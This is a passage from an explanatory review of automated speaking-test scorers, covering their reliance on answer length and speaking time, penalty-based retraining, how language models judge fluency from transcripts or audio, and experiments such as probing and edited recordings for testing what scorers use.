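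So this scorer seems to lean on speaking time more than examiners do, and more than it needs to for good prediction from the audio. Hermann and colleagues' experiments suggest that it may be using speaking time as a substitute for word count, because a network can easily detect speech but has more difficulty estimating the number of words. The weakness could be specific to this network, which was trained on a fairly small corpus. Bannò and colleagues' wav2vec scorer was trained on many more candidates and was much more accurate, but they didn't report how closely its scores followed speaking time.

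### Accurate predictions can still be exploitable

Even the best predictor is reliable only for people who behave like those in its data. Suppose a scorer used only word count and gave it a weight of 0.66. That is reasonable for ordinary data, because a learner who says one standard deviation more words than average usually speaks better, by about two thirds of a standard deviation on the examiners' scale. But a candidate who repeats the last sentence until time runs out can raise the word count by the same amount, and the score with it, without speaking any better.

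Ordinary accuracy figures won't reveal this problem. Knill and colleagues write that annotators identified malpractice answers and left them out of the corpus. That is sensible for a research collection, but it means the scorers were neither trained nor tested on padded answers. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment by Powers and colleagues (2002) in which one writer repeated the same paragraphs 37 times and received the highest possible score from an automated essay scorer and the lowest from a human reader.

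It isn't known whether ModernBERT would make a similar mistake. Its scores correlated even more strongly with the number of different words than with word count, but the two features correlate at 0.953, which makes their effects hard to separate. Repeating a sentence would raise the score if the model responds to length, but not if it responds to variety. Scoring an answer before and after adding a repeated sentence would test this, but Gao and colleagues measured only correlations on ordinary answers.

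### Training a scorer to follow length less

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to change what the training rewards. Training a network means adjusting it to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Their loss for the transcript scorer is:

loss = −ρ(prediction, examiner's score) + λ × ρ(prediction, word count)

The first term rewards agreement with examiners, and the second penalises agreement with word count. The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. The audio scorer's penalty uses speaking time instead of word count. Ranks jump when two answers change places, so the researchers replaced them with a smooth approximation that training can use.

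The penalty applies only to the scorer's output, so it can target a feature, such as length, that isn't one of the scorer's inputs. Some earlier methods penalised a scorer's sensitivity to a particular input. They can't be used for length when the network receives raw sound or plain text and derives length from it.

On the table's figures, a scorer with ModernBERT's correlations has a slightly lower loss than one with Qwen's when there is no penalty. The ModernBERT figures, 0.761 with examiners and 0.874 with word count, are for a version trained on rank agreement. With λ at 0.13, ModernBERT's loss is −0.761 + 0.13 × 0.874 = −0.647 and Qwen's is lower, at −0.755 + 0.13 × 0.733 = −0.660. Training with the penalty should therefore move the scorer towards correlations like Qwen's.

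As Gao and colleagues raised the penalty λ from 0 to 0.30, the correlations between scores and length fell steadily. ModernBERT's correlation with word count matched the examiners' at a λ of about 0.13, and wav2vec's correlation with speaking time matched theirs at about 0.17. The researchers call this setting human alignment. They call stronger penalties malpractice suppression, where a test provider accepts lower accuracy so that scores depend on length less than examiners' scores do.

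At the human-alignment setting, the paper describes the transcript scorer's accuracy as competitive and the audio scorer's loss of accuracy as moderate, but it plots both without giving numbers. A rough comparison is to skip the retraining and subtract a multiple of the feature from the finished scores. Based on the published correlations, subtracting enough word count to match examiners would lower ModernBERT's agreement from 0.76 to about 0.72, and doing the same with speaking time would lower wav2vec's from 0.61 to about 0.57. Retraining ought to do better, since the network can learn to use other evidence of ability, and Qwen's figures suggest that the transcripts contain such evidence.

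Strong penalties make scorers agree much less with examiners. Subtracting word count from ModernBERT's scores until the two no longer correlated would reduce its agreement to about 0.38. Gao and colleagues found that at high λ, agreement could fall so far that the usual method of putting scores back on the examiners' scale might reverse their order, so they had to use a different method.

They argue that the penalty is selective, because the correlation with recogniser confidence hardly changed until λ was high. This is useful evidence, but the test was fairly easy because confidence correlates with word count at only 0.446 and with speaking time at 0.234. More worryingly, the penalty may also remove credit for developing an idea, which usually takes more words, and the experiment did not measure idea development.

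### Pace, pauses and stress remain untested

Speaking rate, pause length and word stress were not among the penalised features. Gao and colleagues say that the method can handle any feature that software can compute, and speaking rate should be straightforward. Pausing, however, correlates negatively with scores, so reducing the loss as written would make that correlation more negative and train the scorer to lower scores more for pausing. Reversing the sign of the feature would fix this.

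Speaking time is also a poor measure of pausing. In a 60-second recording with 45 seconds of speech, the silence might be five 3-second pauses in the middle of clauses, fifteen 1-second pauses between clauses, or a single stretch at the end because the speaker finished early. A penalty based on speaking time would treat all three alike, though only the mid-clause pauses are well supported as a sign of difficulty with the language.

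Penalising the use of word count during training has a different drawback. The number of words in a timed answer is speaking time multiplied by articulation rate, so a scorer trained to ignore word count would also have to give less credit for fast articulation, which deserves credit more than total speaking time does.

### Are examiners the right target?

Matching the examiners' correlation with word count can make a scorer give length too little weight, because random error in examiners' marks weakens their correlation with everything. Suppose the reliability of the marks were 0.8. A scorer that captured exactly what examiners consistently reward would correlate with their marks at √0.8 = 0.89 and with word count at 0.659 ÷ 0.89 = 0.74. Gao and colleagues' criterion would count that as an excess, and the human-alignment setting would push the scorer to give length less weight than examiners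 really do. On this assumption, Qwen's 0.733 would be about right.

Some of the credit examiners give for length is easy to defend. Cambridge English's *Linguaskill Speaking*, a guide to a test that Speak & Improve resembles, describes tasks that require at least two key points, or supporting and opposing arguments with reasons. An answer of 15 words can hardly do that. According to the guide, examiners weigh pronunciation and fluency, language, organisation and task completion, then give one mark for each part of the test. Length can affect several of these judgements at once, and the single mark doesn't show which.

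Evidence from another test suggests that length is linked to scores partly through content. *An Effective Strategy for Modeling Score Ordinality and Non-uniform Intervals* (Lo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used university students' spoken answers, which trained raters had given separate marks for content, delivery and language use. Total silent time was highly informative about delivery marks, while word count was more useful for predicting content marks. Raters may have been responding to the ideas in longer answers, in which case removing word count from a scorer would take away a crude measure of something the test should reward. But they may simply have rewarded length, and a scorer that matches their marks would then repeat that error.

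Malpractice suppression also hurts honest candidates. A penalty that stops padding from raising scores lowers the relative score of someone who says a lot because they have a lot to say. A test provider might do better to detect padded answers, send them to an examiner and leave everyone else's scores unchanged.

In any case, a correlation is an imprecise way to state the goal. A speaker might add 15 words to an answer by repeating a sentence or by giving a relevant new reason. Only the new reason deserves credit, but no value of λ can separate the two, because the penalty depends on word count alone.

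## Do general-purpose language models judge fluency from the sound or from the transcript?

A general-purpose language model can score the fluency of a spoken answer from the transcript alone. Transcripts contain some evidence of delivery, such as repeated words and how much the candidate said. Recordings contain far more, but in most published tests, models that weren't trained on human scores made poor use of it.

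### What the model has to work with

Developers can give a text model the transcript, alone or with timing figures written in words, or give a speech language model the recording.

| Cue | Transcript alone | Transcript with timings in words | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, grammar and content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repetitions, ums and uhs | If the recogniser keeps them | If the recogniser keeps them | Yes |
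| Length and location of pauses | No | If the developer writes them in | Yes |
| Articulation rate | No | If the developer writes it in | Yes |
| Stress and intonation | No | Hard to put into words | Yes |
| Accent and background noise | Only through recognition errors | Mainly through recognition errors | Yes |

"Yes" means that the input contains the cue, whether or not the model uses it. It would be better for the model to ignore accent and noise.

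### Fluency scores without any sound

In *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs*, Bannò, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-72B transcripts from Speak & Improve, along with the official European descriptions of what learners can do at each level. The model had no training on examiners' marks. It judged ten aspects of each part of the test, one at a time, by choosing the description that fitted best. The researchers left out control of pronunciation because a transcript doesn't show it, but kept fluency because hesitations and repetitions in the text partly reveal it.

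The score for each aspect uses the probability that the model gives to every level, not just the most likely one. If the model gives 20% to B1 (3 points), 50% to B2 (4 points) and 30% to C1 (5 points), the score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. Averaging these scores over the ten aspects and then over the parts of the test gives the overall score.

On 300 tests, these scores correlated with examiners' scores at 0.76. The correlation was 0.73 for a smaller text network trained on marks from the same test, and 0.82 for a speech language model trained on the same marks.

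When Bannò and colleagues fitted weights to the ten aspect scores to predict examiners' marks, fluency received the largest weight in two of the four parts. The aspects overlap, so the exact weights are unreliable. The model also had no pauses to measure, so its "fluency" score must reflect something else in the text. Length is a likely candidate, since Gao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B's overall scores had a correlation of 0.733 with word count.

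### Writing the pauses down

In *Read to Hear*, Chen, Ma and Hirschberg (2025) tested how much a written description of the sound helps a text model. They added two strings of phonetic symbols to the transcript, one of which also gave the length of each pause, as in "(0.12s pause)". They used 2,500 short sentences that Mandarin speakers had read aloud for the public Speechocean762 collection, and 50 open answers from learners talking to a chatbot.

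| Input | Correlation with rated fluency, read sentences (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Open answers (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Transcript and sounds, without pauses | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Transcript and sounds, with pauses | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Transcript and both strings of sounds | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| The recording, using the model's audio version | 0.56 | 0.65 |

For the read sentences, the string with pauses gave the biggest improvement. The sounds alone also helped, probably because people who read smoothly tend to pronounce well too. The results for open answers are less certain. With only 50 answers, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.79.

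The audio versions did no better than the text models that were given the pauses in writing. The correlations don't show whether the audio versions picked up the same pauses from the sound or missed many of them and made up for it with other cues.

A transcript contains some evidence about the sound. When Chen, Ma and Hirschberg replaced a large version of the speech recogniser Whisper with a tiny one, the correlation for transcripts of read sentences rose from 0.31 to 0.43. The tiny version makes more mistakes when pronunciation is poor, and the text model can treat the resulting nonsense as a sign of poor speech.

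### A timing formula compared with 80 raters

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) tests whether the way developers write pauses into the prompt matters. The author, Eichi Uehara, works for Aflo Technologies, which runs the scoring system online. The data are 130 speeches from role-plays about part-time jobs, by learners from ten Asian countries and territories. About 80 trained raters scored each speech for fluency. Uehara removed the interviewer's words before measuring anything.

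Uehara first scored the speeches without a language model, by putting five measures on a common scale and averaging them. Four of them measure timing, and the fifth is the speech recogniser's confidence in its words. Uehara decided in advance whether higher or lower values counted as better for each measure, and used no human ratings in the formula.

| Measure | Rank correlation with rated fluency |
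|---|---|
| Mean length of run | 0.75 |
| Share of silence | −0.72 |
| Speech rate | 0.68 |
| Recogniser confidence | 0.60 |
| Frequency of long pauses | −0.58 |
| All five combined | 0.764 |
| All five, blended with a language model's fluency score | 0.818 |

The language model was DeepSeek-chat, which read the transcript with pause information. It gave only about six different scores, and the timing formula helped mainly by ranking speeches that the model had scored the same.

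The "single-human ceiling" in the title is 0.62, the average correlation between one rater's scores and the consensus. The median rater reached 0.73, so a minority of raters who agreed poorly with the rest must have pulled the average down. The median is a fairer comparison. The blended score still exceeds it, agreeing with the consensus better than 81% of the raters did.

However, the ratings were of fluency, so the result doesn't validate timing as a measure of overall speaking ability. It shows that timing predicts how fluent people sound, as earlier studies had found. Articulation rate, the timing cue with the best support as a sign of ability, correlated with these ratings at only 0.08, and Uehara had left it out of the formula.

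The raters also judged nine other qualities, including logic and sophistication, and the five-measure formula correlated with each at 0.68 or more. Among speeches with similar overall ratings, though, a higher formula score went with higher fluency (0.44) and lower sophistication (−0.30). Uehara concludes that the formula measures delivery specifically. Comparing speeches with similar overall ratings produces some of this contrast by itself, because the more fluent of two such speeches will usually be weaker in another respect. Even so, a test that used this formula as its overall score would tend to overrate fluent speakers with less sophisticated answers.

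### Does it matter how the prompt describes the pauses?

Uehara gave DeepSeek the same words with three descriptions of the pauses:

- totals and averages, such as the share of silence, correlated with rated fluency at 0.774
- each pause written at the point where it occurred, at 0.705
- the same marked pauses, plus an instruction to count those in mid-clause before uncommon words more heavily, at 0.687

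This is unexpected, since mid-clause pauses are a better sign of difficulty than pauses between clauses. To see how much chance could explain, Uehara recalculated the differences 10,000 times, each time using 130 speeches drawn at random from the original 130, with repeats allowed. The difference between marked pauses and totals was −0.069, and 95% of its recalculated values lay between −0.15 and +0.08.

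Marking the pauses therefore probably doesn't raise the correlation by more than about 0.08 or lower it by more than about 0.15. The sample is too small to rule out smaller effects, and a gain of 0.05 would be worth having. The extra instruction made a difference of −0.018, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.08. When Uehara separated the speakers by a different method, the instruction appeared to help by 0.08.

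The paper concludes that the fluency signal comes from measured timing, not from how the prompt describes pauses. The experiment supports only part of this, because all three prompts contained pause information. Without a fourth prompt containing only the transcript, we can't tell how much of the 0.774 came from pauses and how much from the words. For the read sentences in *Read to Hear*, a transcript alone did much worse than a transcript with pauses.

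The result also doesn't show that listeners ignore where pauses fall. To use the marked pauses, DeepSeek had to find the clause boundaries and add up the silences on each side of them. Ordinary software can add them up exactly, and Uehara sensibly recommends using it for the timing calculations.

### When the model hears the recording

Reading aloud is a useful test for speech language models because the speaker doesn't choose the words. *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2-Audio, a fairly small open model, all 5,000 Speechocean762 recordings, along with the sentences the speakers were meant to read and a scoring guide. With no training on human scores, the model produced fluency scores that correlated with people's at 0.05, which is close to chance. It gave the less fluent sentences an average of 7.55 out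 of 10 and the more fluent ones 7.59.

The same paper reports that 89.5% of the model's fluency scores were within two points of the human scores. But most human scores in this collection are fairly high, as were the model's, so a scorer that gave every sentence an 8 might do about as well.

Training changed the result substantially. In *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026), the same group trained Qwen2-Audio on half of the recordings and tested it on the other half, this time without the intended sentences. The fluency correlation was between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the training method. Since the readers didn't choose their words, most of the information probably came from the sound. The correlation for pronunciation accuracy was only 0.70 to 0.76, although human raters agreed more about accuracy than about fluency. Parikh and colleagues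 suggest that timing is easier for software to compute than the quality of individual sounds.

The untrained model may already have contained this information without using it. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) tested 19 open audio models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in November 2026. It compared each model's answers about a recording with its answers about a synthetic voice reading the same words. On questions about features such as stress and intonation, the original recording raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points for the average open model, but by 26 points for Gemini.

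Peng and colleagues then studied two of the open models more closely. In Gemma-4 12B, a simple classifier applied to an early layer correctly identified the higher-pitched of two stretches of speech 98% of the time. The model's own answers were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The classifier had an advantage, because it was trained for this task and given the start and end of each stretch. But training a small set of extra weights in the other model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, raised its accuracy on questions about sound patterns from 34% to 78%. The researchers didn't test fluency scoring, but their results offer a plausible explanation of Qwen2-Audio's improvement.

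Some commercial models have had difficulty judging speaking rate. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that GPT-4o-Audio was far worse than people at comparing speaking rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that newer models may do better, but the results don't show how well it would score a speaking test.

### Open answers

In open answers, both the words and the sound carry information about ability. For *OpenEnded*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 answers by Mandarin speakers to a chatbot's questions, and three people rated each answer. Without being trained on human scores, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave fluency scores that correlated with the raters' at 0.45, and Gemini 2.5's correlated at 0.48.

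Chen, Zhou and colleagues then trained an audio scorer called VoxPA on Gemini 2.0's scores for nearly 8,800 other answers. VoxPA's fluency scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.70, compared with 0.45 for Gemini's. This can happen if Gemini's scores contain a lot of random error, which VoxPA could not learn. If everything VoxPA missed in Gemini's scores was random, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.45 ÷ 0.70 = 0.64, and about 59% of the variance in Gemini's scores would be error (1 − 0.64²).

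On this reading, Gemini responds to something that people hear as fluency, but very inconsistently. VoxPA takes audio, so it may well respond partly to pauses and pace. But it is built on a speech recogniser, so it could also have learned from the words.

For overall marks, access to the audio seems to add little once a scorer has enough training data. In *Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using Speech Large Language Models*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-Audio on about 1,000 Linguaskill candidates.

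| Scorer | Correlation with examiners' overall marks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, no training on marks | 0.640 |
| wav2vec 2.0, trained | 0.934 |
| Text network reading transcripts, trained | 0.942 |
| Qwen2-Audio, trained | 0.954 |

The trained speech language model, Qwen2-Audio, outperformed the transcript scorer by only 0.012. The gap was wider on the read-aloud part (0.845 against 0.771), where the words provide less information. Qwen2-Audio is also a much larger network than the transcript scorer, so these gains may not all come from the sound.

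Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Audio on the read-aloud answers alone. Its scores for the whole test still correlated with examiners' at 0.911, which the researchers take as a sign that the model can assess grammar and word use. It may have some knowledge of grammar from earlier training, but people reading aloud don't choose their grammar or vocabulary. The model could instead learn about pace and pronunciation from the read-aloud marks and use them as proxies for the rest. If those proxies work well for ordinary candidates, we might expect a correlation of 0.911.

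### Do the model's reasons show what it used?

A speech language model can also explain its score. In *OpenEnded*, Gemini typically explained a fluency score of 2 by citing frequent pauses and fillers, and a 4 by citing only occasional hesitations. Someone who knew only the scores could have written these explanations. Gemini's explanations of accuracy scores varied more because they often referred to particular words.

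Chen, Ma and Hirschberg checked the models' explanations against the recordings by hand. They judged about 76% of GPT-4o-mini's text and over 90% of Gemini's to be correct or useful. One explanation called a 0.21-second pause a bit long, although fluency researchers often ignore silences that short. Even a correct description is weak evidence of what a model based its score on, because the model could describe the pauses accurately but score the vocabulary.

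The most direct test in speech scoring is *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen2-Audio to rate a sentence and then explain its ratings. Another language model extracted each explanation's claims about fluency and about particular words and sounds, and the researchers compared these with the ratings.

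| What the explanation described | Correlation with the model's own ratings | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of the sentence | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy of particular words | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of particular sounds | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Parikh and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but it shows only that the explanations are consistent with the ratings. The model produces its ratings first, so its explanations can simply restate them. The model's fluency ratings correlated with people's at 0.73, so explanations that only restated them, with some error, would correlate with people's ratings at about 0.86 × 0.73 = 0.63. The actual figure was 0.66, which is consistent with restatement. The explanations were least reliable where they were most specific. One cited an error in the second letter of "TROOPS", which is a comment about spelling.

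A stronger test of a model's explanation is to change the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) inserts a random adjective into written text. If the model's answer changes, its new explanation should mention the added word. For speech, a researcher could lengthen the silences in a recording. If the fluency score fell and the explanation mentioned only vocabulary, the explanation would be misleading. An unchanged score would reveal nothing about the explanation. None of the three speech-scoring studies that examined explanations ran such a test.

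Researchers can also edit a model's explanation and have the model decide again, to see whether its decision changes. *VeriSpoof* (2026) does this with a model that detects synthetic speech, because such a model can decide from the audio and then write reasons to match. This test suits models that write their explanation before giving a decision. Parikh and colleagues' scorer writes its explanation after the ratings, so editing the explanation could not change the ratings.

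## How can an experiment show what a scorer is using?

The most direct way to find out whether a scorer relies on pauses is to change the pauses in a recording and score it again. Someone has to edit the recordings, check the edits and have examiners score the results. Four other methods need only ordinary recordings. The table lists all five from least to most revealing about reliance, although the order of the middle three is debatable.

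| Method | What stays fixed | What a positive result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | The trained network | A layer of the network contains information about the feature | The score may not depend on that information |
| Partial correlation | Examiners' scores or other features, through statistical adjustment | The scorer's output still follows the feature | An accurate scorer can show the same pattern |
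| Removing a feature and retraining | The training answers and examiners' scores | The other features can't fully replace it | The result describes a new scorer |
| Attribution | The trained scorer and the answer | The method assigns part of the score to the feature | The result depends on the method's assumptions |
| Editing the audio | The scorer and the rest of the recording | The edit changed the score | The edit may alter more than the researcher intended |

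### Information that a network doesn't use

A probe, such as the classifier that found pitch in Gemma-4, is a small statistical model that researchers train to recover a property from the numbers inside a network. The probe learns its own way of extracting that property, and the part of the network that produces the score may do nothing similar.

A probe can find information in a model that the model's answers don't reflect. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested seven audio language models on recordings from an experiment in which people put a hand in ice water or warm water, read neutral sentences aloud and rated their pain. All seven models did about as well as guessing when they judged from the sound whether a speaker was in pain. Yet a probe on an early layer of one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, was right 74% of the time for speakers the probe wasn't trained on. When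 speakers stated their pain rating in words, the model itself was right 99% of the time.

Some information about the sound lasted much further into the model, and a probe on its final layers could still recover about half of the variance in pitch. But when Li and colleagues played the model two versions of a sentence, 16 semitones apart, it identified the higher one only 60% of the time, which could be chance with 100 pairs. Three human listeners got every pair they heard right. Google's Gemini models did well on this pitch test but still couldn't detect pain, so a model may be able to identify a cue without using it for another judgement.

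Finding pauses or stress inside a speaking-test scorer is therefore weak evidence that they affect its scores, as Labroo and colleagues also found. A probe that fails to find them isn't conclusive either, because a more powerful one might succeed. For example, on the same early layer of Qwen, the simplest probe reached 69% and the most complex reached 74%.

### Analysing ordinary answers

Partial correlation measures how strongly two things are related after adjusting for a third. It can show whether software gives higher scores to longer answers among those that examiners scored the same. Based on Gao and colleagues' figures, the partial correlation between ModernBERT's scores and word count, adjusted for examiners' scores, is 0.76.

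That looks like strong evidence of a shortcut, but an equally accurate predictor that used length only as much as accuracy required would reach 0.75. Gao and colleagues' own criterion has the same weakness. Researchers could adjust for vocabulary and grammar instead of examiners' marks, but they can adjust only for what they have measured.

Removing a feature and retraining the scorer can understate the feature's influence, because other measures can replace it. This probably happened in Bamdev and colleagues' study. The method is also awkward for a neural scorer that receives raw audio, because it has no pause measurement to delete. Researchers would have to even out the pauses in every training recording.

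Attribution methods leave the trained scorer unchanged and divide its score for one answer among the input features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected score when that feature is added, with features added one at a time in every possible order. SHAP, a widely used tool, estimates these values. The result depends on what the method assumes about the features it hasn't added yet.

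Suppose a scorer outputs only a candidate's speaking rate, in standard deviations from the average, so pauses have no separate effect. One candidate speaks one standard deviation faster than average and pauses one standard deviation less often. Among all candidates, speaking rate and pause frequency correlate at −0.70.

- If the method treats the two features as independent, speaking rate contributes 1.00 and pausing contributes 0.
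- If it allows for the correlation, knowing only the pause frequency already raises the expected score by 0.70, and adding the speaking rate raises it by another 0.30. In the opposite order, speaking rate contributes 1.00 and pausing nothing. The averages are 0.65 for speaking rate and 0.35 for pausing.

The second version attributes about a third of the score to a feature that isn't in the scorer's formula. The first avoids this, but only by using combinations of features that few people produce.

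Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, gradually changes a neutral input into the real one and measures how sensitive the score is to each part of the input along the way. A part's contribution is the score's average sensitivity to it, multiplied by how much it changed. If the neutral input is silence, an obvious choice for audio, a pause of pure digital silence doesn't change at all, so its contribution is zero however much it lowers the speaker's score. In a real recording, with faint background noise, the pause's contribution could still be misleadingly small.

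### How listeners respond to edited speech

Editing the audio avoids these problems, but the change in score means little without a comparison, usually with how people respond to the same edit.

Munro and Derwing (2001), in *Modeling Perceptions of the Accentedness and Comprehensibility of L2 Speech*, used software to speed up and slow down sentences by people speaking English as a second language. Listeners tended to give the best ratings for accent and ease of understanding to speech somewhat faster than learners usually produce, and lower ratings to very fast or very slow speech. The edits didn't change anyone's command of English, so the pace itself must have affected the ratings. A scorer that adds the same amount for every extra syllable per second would keep raising scores at speeds where these listeners lowered theirs.

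After studying what makes speech sound fluent, Bosker and colleagues ran an experiment on pauses. They took extracts of about 20 seconds from ten native and ten non-native speakers of Dutch. The non-native speakers paused 6.5 times per 100 syllables, nearly as often as the speaker in the 20-second worked example (6.7). The researchers made three versions of each extract. In one, they shortened nearly all the pauses to less than 0.15 seconds, too short to count as pauses. In the other two, the pauses averaged about 0.4 and 0.9 seconds.

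The analysis covered 58 listeners, who rated fluency on a nine-point scale. According to the published estimates, the version without pauses scored about 0.3 points higher than the one with short pauses and 0.9 points higher than the one with long pauses. Lengthening the pauses by half a second lowered the rating by just over half a point, or about 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The drop was similar for native and non-native speakers. A second experiment altered speed, which also affected ratings of both groups similarly.

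So smoother delivery makes the same speech sound more fluent, even when the speaker's language ability hasn't changed. But the listeners were told to pay attention to pauses and speed, so examiners judging overall speaking ability might respond less to them. The native speakers also scored 2.3 points higher than the non-native speakers, although the two groups paused about equally often, so pausing was far from the only influence.

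Kahng (2017), in *The effect of pause location on perceived fluency*, changed where pauses fell and found that this also affected how fluent both native and second-language speakers sounded. This agrees with the correlational evidence that mid-clause pauses matter most. An experiment that changes only the length of pauses would therefore miss an important part of how people hear them.

### Designing an edited-audio test

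Suppose a company wants to know whether its scorer relies too much on timing or stress. The 20-second answer has 60 syllables and 5 seconds of silence. The company could make these versions, all with the same words:

| Version | Length | Speech rate (syllables per second) | Articulation rate (syllables per second) | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.0 s | 3.0 | 4.0 | 25% |
| Put through the editing software without a change | 20.0 s | 3.0 | 4.0 | 25% |
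| Pauses halved | 17.5 s | 3.4 | 4.0 | 14% |
| Pauses doubled | 25.0 s | 2.4 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Articulation 10% faster, same pauses | 18.6 s | 3.2 | 4.4 | 27% |
| Articulation 10% slower, same pauses | 21.7 s | 2.8 | 3.6 | 23% |
| Mid-clause pauses moved to clause boundaries | 20.0 s | 3.0 | 4.0 | 25% |
| Stress moved in three words | 20.0 s | 3.0 | 4.0 | 25% |

The test then has six steps.

1. Collect real answers from speakers of many levels and first languages. An edit that helps a hesitant speaker may do nothing for a fast one.
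2. Change one feature at a time, and change it in both directions where that makes sense. Use more than one size of edit, because people's response to pace follows a curve.
3. Make the unchanged copy with the same software and settings as the edited versions, so that it contains the same kind of processing.
4. Measure every version to confirm that the intended feature changed and that others did not, and have people listen for clicks and unnatural joins.
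5. Run the scorer on all the versions and save the transcripts. If the recogniser returns different words after an edit, the score may have changed for that reason.
6. Have examiners score the versions without knowing which they are hearing. Then subtract the score of the unchanged copy from that of each edited version, separately for the software and the examiners, and compare the differences.

The experiment needs the unchanged copy because the processing itself can affect the score. In *Data Augmentation for L2 English Speaking Assessment using TTS*, Bannò, Karanasou and colleagues (2026) recreated 100 learners' answers with the same words in a cloned version of each learner's voice. An audio scorer's correlation with the learners' placement-test scores fell from 0.68 to 0.57. A transcript scorer's correlation also fell, from 0.68 to 0.65, presumably because the speech recogniser produced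 slightly different transcripts. Voice cloning alters a recording much more than shortening silences does, and it probably changed the timing as well, but the processing in smaller edits can also affect scores.

Blind scoring also needs care. Bosker and colleagues gave each listener only one version of each extract, so nobody could compare versions directly. Afterwards they asked the listeners whether they had noticed anything odd, and excluded 14 of the original 73 because their answers suggested they had noticed the pause edits.

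Stress is the hardest feature to edit. Software can make a syllable longer, louder or higher without changing its vowel, but many of the stress errors that confuse listeners change vowels too. One solution is to use synthetic speech for every version, including the control. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) moved word stress by giving a speech synthesiser an altered pronunciation. Three linguists then rated each clip on every applicable aspect of speech, not just the one the researchers had tried to change, which is a good way to catch side effects. *The effect of speech rhythm and speaking rate on assessment of pronunciation* describes a similar solution for rhythm, using synthetic sentences that had identical sounds and intonation and differed only in rhythm, speaking rate or both.

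Halving the pauses also shortens the recording by 2.5 seconds, so a scorer that uses total length might respond to the shorter length rather than to the pauses. Adding 2.5 seconds of background noise to the end would restore the length, but a scorer might treat it as time the candidate failed to use. It would be sensible to test the edited recording both with and without the added noise.

The examiners' side of the comparison also needs a large sample. Suppose each examiner's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and a different examiner scores each version. With 100 answers, the average difference between two versions would be accurate only to within about 0.2 points, which may be as large as the effect. With 800 answers, it would be accurate to within about 0.07 points.

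### Reading the results

The numbers below are invented. They are average changes on a five-point scale, compared with the original recording.

| Version | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C | Scorer D | Examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Pauses halved | +0.2 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Pauses doubled | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

Scorer A relies on pause length about as much as examiners do. Scorer B's scores shift 0.3 points more than examiners' in each direction, probably because it uses pause length as a shortcut. Scorer C ignores pause length, which examiners take into account, so it may underrepresent the construct. Scorer D raises its score by the same amount for all three processed versions, which means it is responding to the editing software and not to pauses. Without the unchanged copy, a test of halved pauses alone would have suggested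 that scorer D rewards smooth delivery.

An average can hide large changes in individual scores. If halving the pauses raised half of the scores by 0.4 points and lowered the other half by 0.4, the average change would be zero, even though the scorer would be unfair to many candidates. The company should also compare changes by level and by first language. It should measure them on the final scale that candidates see, because a model's raw predictions are often closer together than examiners' scores.

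If a test's construct excludes pausing, even scorer A has a shortcut, although it matches the examiners.

### Edits that failed their own checks

Li and colleagues' pain study is a good example of how to check edits. After training their best probe, they altered seven features of the recordings to see which ones it relied on. They used 24 trial recordings to choose the size of each edit, and compared the edited clips with copies that had gone through the same software unchanged.

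The researchers had planned to test ten features, but three failed the checks: irregularity of pitch, irregularity of loudness, and breathiness. The software couldn't reliably reduce any of the three, and when the researchers compared two strengths of increase, 9% to 10% of the pairs showed no change in the right direction.

The speed edit worked as intended, but its results could be mistaken for strong reliance on speed. Speeding the clips up changed 22% of the probe's answers and slowing them down changed 26%, but both edits tended to push the probe towards answering "pain". If the probe had been responding to speed, the two edits should have pushed it in opposite directions. Li and colleagues concluded that it was responding to traces left by the audio processing.

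The pause edit passed the checks. Longer pauses made the probe less likely to output "pain", and chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But the edit also shifted some measures of background loudness and tone about five times as much as it shifted the pause measure, relative to each measure's normal variation. The researchers reported these side effects but did not use them to reject edits, so the pause result is less secure. Their software stretched or compressed the existing silence. Bosker and colleagues instead inserted silence taken from the same recording, which should preserve the background sound better.

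The probe also relied only slightly on loudness, although loudness was one of the two features most strongly associated with pain. A feature can therefore predict the outcome well without influencing a particular model much. Li and colleagues tested the probe, so these results don't show what affects the language model's own answers.

### Giving people and software the same clips

In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) compared models with human listeners. They tested six models that predict how natural a recording sounds, and had 15 native Japanese listeners rate the same 656 clips in mixed order.

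In Japanese, the pattern of high and low pitch can distinguish one word from another. The researchers used a speech synthesiser to reverse this pattern in some phrases, creating errors like those a learner of English might make by stressing the wrong syllable.

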